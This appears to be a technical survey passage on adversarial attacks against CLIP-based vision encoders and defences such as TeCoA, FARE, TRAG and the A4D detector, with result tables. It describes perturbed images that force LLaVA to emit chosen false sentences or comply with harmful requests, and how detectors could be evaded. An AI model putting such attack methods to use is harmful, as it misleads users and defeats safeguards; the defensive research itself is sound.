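A private or unusual output head may not protect a system built on a public encoder. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested whether attacks transfer between two image-captioning systems, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which share a CLIP encoder but have different language models and connecting layers. They altered photographs by up to 4/255 to ruin one system's captions, then gave the same photographs to the other. LLaVA's CIDEr score, normally about 115, fell to 3.1 on images built against LLaVA and to 25.5 on images built against OpenFlamingo. OpenFlamingo's score fell from about 80 to 8.3 on the images built against LLaVA.

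The attack worked even though the attacker had computed gradients through the wrong language model. Keeping the head secret helps somewhat when the victim has a single decision boundary, as fake-image detectors do, but even then SIAA compensated with a substitute trained on 200 images. Better protection requires changing the encoder, checking its embeddings, or altering the image before it reaches the encoder.

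### TeCoA and FARE

Adversarial training uses PGD to raise the loss on each image, then adjusts the weights to lower it again. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of defences for models like CLIP, explains that the standard version destroys CLIP's ability to classify images by new class names because it breaks the match between images and texts.

TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues published in 2023, tries to preserve that match. It freezes the text encoder $g$ and trains the image encoder $f$ with

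$$\min_f \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} -\log\frac{e^{\cos(f(x_i+\delta),\,g(t_{y_i}))}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(f(x_i+\delta),\,g(t_k))}},$$

where the $t_k$ are sentences naming the classes in the training data and $t_{y_i}$ is the correct one for image $x_i$. Training therefore makes the attacked image more similar to its own class sentence than to the others.

FARE, the method of Schlarmann and colleagues, uses neither labels nor texts. It compares the attacked image's embedding with the one that the original encoder $f_0$ gives the unaltered image:

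$$\min_f \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} \lVert f(x_i+\delta)-f_0(x_i)\rVert_2^2 .$$

The search for δ is essentially the backbone attack, and training undoes its effect. Since δ = 0 is also within the budget, the loss can be low only if unaltered images keep nearly their original embeddings. An owner can then swap in the new encoder without changing the head.

Schlarmann and colleagues identify two weaknesses in TeCoA's loss. It covers only the training classes, so the encoder may distort embeddings in ways that matter for other texts. It also doesn't depend on the embedding's length. If training changed an embedding from (3, 4) to (30, 40), every cosine would stay the same, but LLaVA's language model uses the unscaled numbers, so its inputs would be ten times too large.

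Both methods were trained on ImageNet with CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder, which took about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy over 13 other datasets.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | Others, clean | Others at 2/255 | Others at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 80.2% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
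| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 74.2% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 75.2% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.4% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE's advantage over TeCoA is mostly in clean accuracy, where it leads by about 7 points on datasets outside the training data. Under attack the two are close, though TeCoA is well ahead at 4/255 when both train at 2/255. FARE also reduces clean accuracy much more on some datasets than on average. On satellite pictures, it fell from 62.6% to 25.4% with the milder version of FARE and to 18.3% with the stronger one.

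These attacks used the gradients of the retrained encoders. A retrained encoder has no separate protective mechanism to get around, so a white-box attack on its weights already tests it against an attacker who knows the defence, provided the attack is strong enough. Schlarmann and colleagues' hardest test ran for 10,000 steps and tried to make LLaVA output one of six chosen sentences, such as a false financial warning, for 25 images each. The attack succeeded every time against the original encoder and never against either encoder trained at 4/255. They conclude that such attacks are "no longer possible", which is too strong, since 150 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%.

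Making LLaVA produce an exact sentence is also much harder than making it give a wrong answer. At 4/255, the stronger version of FARE raised LLaVA's caption score under attack from 3.1 to 40.9, still well below its score of 102.4 without an attack. On questions about text in pictures, LLaVA with this version of FARE was 10.9% accurate under attack and 27.6% accurate without one. With the original encoder, it was 37.1% accurate on clean pictures.

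### The successors

Later methods try to keep more of what CLIP learned. In *Robustifying Zero-Shot Vision Language Models by Subspaces Alignment* (ICCV 2025), Dong, Koniusz and colleagues train on groups of embeddings. They produce 20 variants of each picture with a program that applies random-looking changes, and collect 20 phrasings for each class, such as "This is a picture of a lion". Each group's embeddings vary mainly in a few directions, which span a subspace. Training aligns the picture's subspace with that of the correct class and pushes it away from those of other classes and of negated sentences ("This is not a picture of a lion"). It also aligns the subspace of the attacked variants with that of the clean ones.

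The method is meant to benefit any picture whose embedding falls within the aligned subspace, including pictures not seen in training. With CLIP's smaller ViT-B/32 encoder and a budget of 1/255, it averaged 61.7% accuracy on clean images from 15 datasets and 42.2% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. FARE averaged 59.7% and 37.2%, and the original CLIP averaged 64.9% on clean images. The next-best method under attack, at 38.1%, was PMG-AFT, which keeps the new model's predictions close to the original model's. The lead over PMG-AFT was 4.1 points at 1/255, but only 1.0 when training and testing both used 2/255.

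*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) introduces TRAG, the newest method, which is based on which changes to an embedding do harm. Let $\Delta$ be the attacked image's embedding in the new encoder minus the clean image's embedding in the original one, with both embeddings scaled to length 1. Methods like FARE penalise $\Delta$ equally in all directions, while methods that match predictions penalise it only along the differences between the embeddings of the class texts used in training. If those texts are "cat" at (1, 0, 0) and "dog" at (0, 1, 0), a change along the third axis does not affect the comparison between them, but it could ruin the match with "indoors" at (0, 0, 1).

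TRAG penalises all directions that the text encoder uses, in proportion to how strongly it uses them. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet class names, the program calculates how the text's embedding would respond to small changes in its words' input vectors. Directions with a larger response get a larger penalty, and each image gets a mixture of these penalties, weighted toward the class names it resembles:

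$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TRAG}}=\Delta^{\top} M_x\,\Delta .$$

Suppose there are two directions and the response in the first is three times as strong. With a total weight of 2, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5. Multiplying each weight by the square of a 0.3 change gives a penalty of 0.135 in the first direction and 0.045 in the second. Equal weights would give 0.09 for both. TRAG adds the weighted penalty to TeCoA's loss.

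Cui and colleagues compared seven methods on the ViT-L/14 encoder, trained on ImageNet with a budget of 2/255. The accuracies are averages over 16 datasets. The last column is LLaVA's caption score under an attack with the same budget, after they replaced only its encoder.

| Method | What training tries to preserve | Clean | Under attack | LLaVA captions under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | match with class texts | 64.1% | 40.0% | 40.4 |
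| PMG-AFT | class texts and original predictions | 63.9% | 43.4% | 35.8 |
| TGA-ZSR | class texts and original attention | 60.8% | 40.3% | 42.1 |
| AGFT | softened original predictions | 67.4% | 46.8% | 38.4 |
| FARE | original embedding | 69.1% | 45.0% | 70.1 |
| QT-AFT | original embedding, with captions | 69.1% | 45.4% | 71.3 |
| TRAG | class texts and weighted embedding | 70.8% | 49.5% | 73.5 |

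AGFT does better than FARE on classification, but LLaVA's captions under attack are no better with AGFT than with TeCoA. Only the three methods that keep the embedding near its original position hold the caption score above 70. Robust accuracy in classification is therefore not a reliable guide for choosing an encoder to protect other kinds of systems.

TRAG leads in every column, though its new penalty accounts for little of the gain. Cui and colleagues replaced the weighted penalty with an equally weighted one on ViT-B/32, without changing the rest of the training. Robust accuracy was 34.4%, compared with 35.1% for TRAG and 29.3% for FARE. Most of the improvement over FARE apparently comes from combining embedding matching with labels. The averages include ImageNet, on which all the methods trained. Without it, TRAG's lead over AGFT on ViT-B/32 shrinks from 1.5 to 1.0 points. TRAG takes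 about as long to train as TeCoA, roughly four hours on two ordinary graphics cards for the smaller encoder.

Rankings also depend on how each method was trained. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports a 23.84% gain in robust accuracy for TGA-ZSR over FARE, but the two tie at 29.3% in Cui and colleagues' comparison on ViT-B/32. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), which introduced QT-AFT, gives a likely reason: TGA-ZSR was trained on 100,000 small images in 200 classes, and the same settings work less well on ImageNet. It also reports that TeCoA improves with more PGD steps than its developers used and a different optimiser. Cui and colleagues trained TeCoA for ten epochs, as in the original settings, so their figures may understate its performance.

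The attacks on LLaVA may also have been too weak. At 2/255, FARE's caption score was 70.1 in Cui and colleagues' harder test, but 53.6 under a longer sequence of attacks that Schlarmann and colleagues designed. In question answering, FARE was more accurate under Cui and colleagues' combination of attacks (50.7%) than under a single attack (48.1%), so the combination was clearly not the worst case.

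### Training against embedding attacks or output attacks

Defenders can also choose which attack to use during training. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) compared training on perturbations that push the embedding away from its original position with training on perturbations that raise the classification loss. They tested both methods on two models that identify birds from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. The models were ConvNeXt, which is a convolutional network, and AudioProtoPNet, which uses the same type of encoder but classifies by comparing parts of the embedding with learned examples.

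The first two columns below show mean average precision on clean recordings, which is higher when a model ranks recordings that contain a species above those that don't. The other columns show AudioProtoPNet's robustness score, which is 1 if the attack has no effect and 0 if it destroys performance.

| Training | ConvNeXt, clean | AudioProtoPNet, clean | Embedding attack, ε = 0.05 | Output attack, ε = 0.01 |
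|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Against embedding attacks | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Against output attacks | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Unlike with CLIP, adversarial training improved performance on unaltered inputs. The models were trained mostly on clear recordings of single birds but tested on recordings from noisy habitats, so training on altered inputs probably helped them cope with the difference. The gain was largest on a particularly noisy set of recordings.

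More surprisingly, training against output attacks protected the model from embedding attacks better than training against embedding attacks did. This counts against always training on the attack a defender expects. But it is not strong evidence against FARE, because both versions trained the model to give similar outputs for clean and attacked recordings, and neither trained it to give them similar embeddings.

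The embedding attack used in training may also have been weak. It took a single gradient step on the cosine distance, whose gradient is zero at the original input. Heinrich and colleagues slightly randomised the network's weights during this step, which makes the gradient nonzero, but its direction is partly random.

Neither version withstood a serious output attack. The score fell below 0.01 for all models when ε was 0.05 or more on the scale of the standardised spectrograms. An encoder that resists embedding attacks can therefore still fail completely when the attacker knows the head.

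### Can one encoder protect every system?

Schlarmann and colleagues claim that FARE makes all visual tasks that rely on CLIP robust. This would follow if the loss reached zero, because an attacked image would have the same embedding as the original and every head would give the same output for both. They also prove that a small change in an image's embedding can cause only a small change in its cosine similarity with the embedding of any text, including texts absent from training. If the original embedding has length 10 and the new one is 1 away, the cosine similarity changes by at most 0.2. This limit is loose for CLIP, whose classifications depend on much smaller differences.

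The remaining error is large enough to matter in practice. Cui and colleagues measured the distance between attacked and original embeddings on 15 datasets that the encoders had not trained on. The distance for FARE corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.90, yet only 39.7% of the original model's correct predictions stayed correct under attack. TRAG's embeddings moved further, to a cosine of about 0.86, but 46.3% of the predictions stayed correct. This supports Cui and colleagues' objection that protecting all directions equally is not the best use of a limited capacity to resist attacks.

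A further objection, suggested by the bird-sound results, is that training on the task's own output may protect a system better than any general-purpose encoder could. However, Zhang, Jha and colleagues expected adversarial training to make shared embeddings much less accurate, which was too pessimistic for captions. The milder version of FARE lowered LLaVA's clean caption score only from 115.5 to 109.9.

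One encoder can give many systems partial protection against small perturbations without any retraining of their heads, which is less than Schlarmann and colleagues claim. The protection varies so much between tasks that each system's owner has to measure it, and it shrinks as the perturbations grow. In a test with images designed to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests, FARE reduced the number of harmful answers from 24 to 15 out of 40 at 16/255, about the same as the 13 given without an attack. At 64/255, LLaVA with FARE still gave 23. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness.

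### Detecting attacked inputs

A detector checks whether an input is unusual without changing the encoder. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* does this at every layer by finding the 75 training examples with embeddings closest to the input's and counting how many have a label other than the predicted one. It compares this count with those of ordinary inputs to score the prediction's credibility. When an attack targets the output, the input's neighbours in the early layers typically still belong to the correct class, so the neighbours' labels differ between layers.

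Against one attack on traffic signs, the method's accuracy was 74.5%, compared with 3.0% for the ordinary network. Against another, its accuracy was only 13.6%, compared with 6.5% for the ordinary network, although most of the wrong predictions received low credibility. Rejecting low-credibility predictions would also reject some harmless inputs. House numbers rotated by 45°, for example, had an average credibility score of 18%. The defence also needs labelled examples of every class, so the owner must collect some before using it on a new task.

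An obvious way to attack this defence is with a feature adversary, which tends to acquire its guide's neighbours. Papernot and McDaniel, who developed the defence, tested it against an attacker who knew how it worked and had its training data. For each picture, the attacker chose a guide from another class that was close to it at the first layer, then altered the picture to match the guide's embedding at that layer. The attack changed the prediction for 19.6% of handwritten digits (MNIST) at ε = 0.3 and 70.0% of house numbers (SVHN) at ε = 0.1.

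They reply that the successful images also looked different to a person. Many were ambiguous, and others now showed the wrong digit. This is a fair point at these budgets, which allow changes of about 76 and 25 colour levels, but it does not show that smaller changes would fail. The reported rates are a lower bound because the attacker used only one guide and one layer, while a stronger attack could adjust the image until its neighbours at every layer belonged to the wrong class.

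A4D, the detector of Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, does not need to know the victim at all. It compares the picture's CLIP embedding with ten sentences such as "An image with corrupted pixels". The score is

$$s(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{10} v_j\,\frac{\cos(f(x),g(t_j))-\mu_j}{\sigma_j},$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of the similarity to sentence $t_j$ among 200 clean pictures from the owner's dataset. The weights $v_j$ follow the direction in which the ten similarities vary most among those pictures. A new task therefore requires only 200 unlabelled pictures, and the check takes about a hundredth of a second.

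At 8/255, the AUC for detecting PGD was between 0.95 and 1.00 on four classifiers. It was only 0.63 to 0.86 for DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which search for the smallest change that fools the classifier. Krakover and colleagues found that the perturbations from these two attacks follow the edges in the picture, while those from the other attacks look more like noise, to which CLIP is sensitive. The results also depend heavily on the choice of sentences. "A noisy image" was useless, and the researchers chose the ten sentences by their performance on a validation set, so the method is less independent of particular attacks than its description suggests.

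A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a threshold catches 95% of attacked pictures and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. If 100 of 100,000 uploads are attacks, the detector catches 95 of them and flags 1,998 harmless pictures.

Krakover and colleagues tested only attacks on classifiers' outputs, by attackers who did not know about the detector. Because CLIP is public and the score is a simple function of its embedding, an attacker who knows about the detector could add $s(x)$ to the attack's loss and push the image away from the ten sentences, just as other attacks push an image away from its caption. The consistency check in *Adversarial Illusions* lost much of its value even though the attack had adapted only to JPEG compression. Until someone tests A4D against an attack designed to evade it, its results apply only to attackers who are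 unaware of it.

### New weights and cleaned inputs

Full fine-tuning changes the encoder's weights to suit the owner's task, and any protection is a side effect. Tests by Pulfer and colleagues and by Arakelyan and colleagues gave different results on how much it helps. In both, the attacker used the public weights and didn't try to predict how fine-tuning would change them. A better-prepared attacker could fine-tune several copies of the public encoder on similar data and attack them together, as attackers of closed models already do with several encoders.

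Ordinary fine-tuning also does not make the new weights robust, so it offers no protection if they leak. It requires more data than training a head, and its effect does not extend to other systems. Schlarmann and colleagues suggest that developers who fine-tune the encoder also apply FARE to the finished version. This can make it more robust with little extra computation, though they have not tested the combination.

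Cleaning the input is meant to remove the perturbation before the encoder receives the picture. Compression and blurring are the simplest methods, and they only slightly reduce a DINOv2 classifier's accuracy on clean pictures. A more complex method uses a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step. The owner adds enough noise to mask the perturbation, then uses the model to restore a natural-looking picture, but this can change details that the task depends on.

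*Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that large text-to-image models can provide robustness for classes named only in words, without the ImageNet-sized training set that TeCoA needs. This would suit an owner who has little data, and it would leave the encoder unchanged. But testing with an attack that ignores the defence is more misleading for cleaning than for any other defence. Illusions, for example, mostly survived JPEG compression once the attack took it into account. A fair test of a diffusion-based cleaner would also have to let the attacker compute gradients through the cleaning steps and average them over the random noise.
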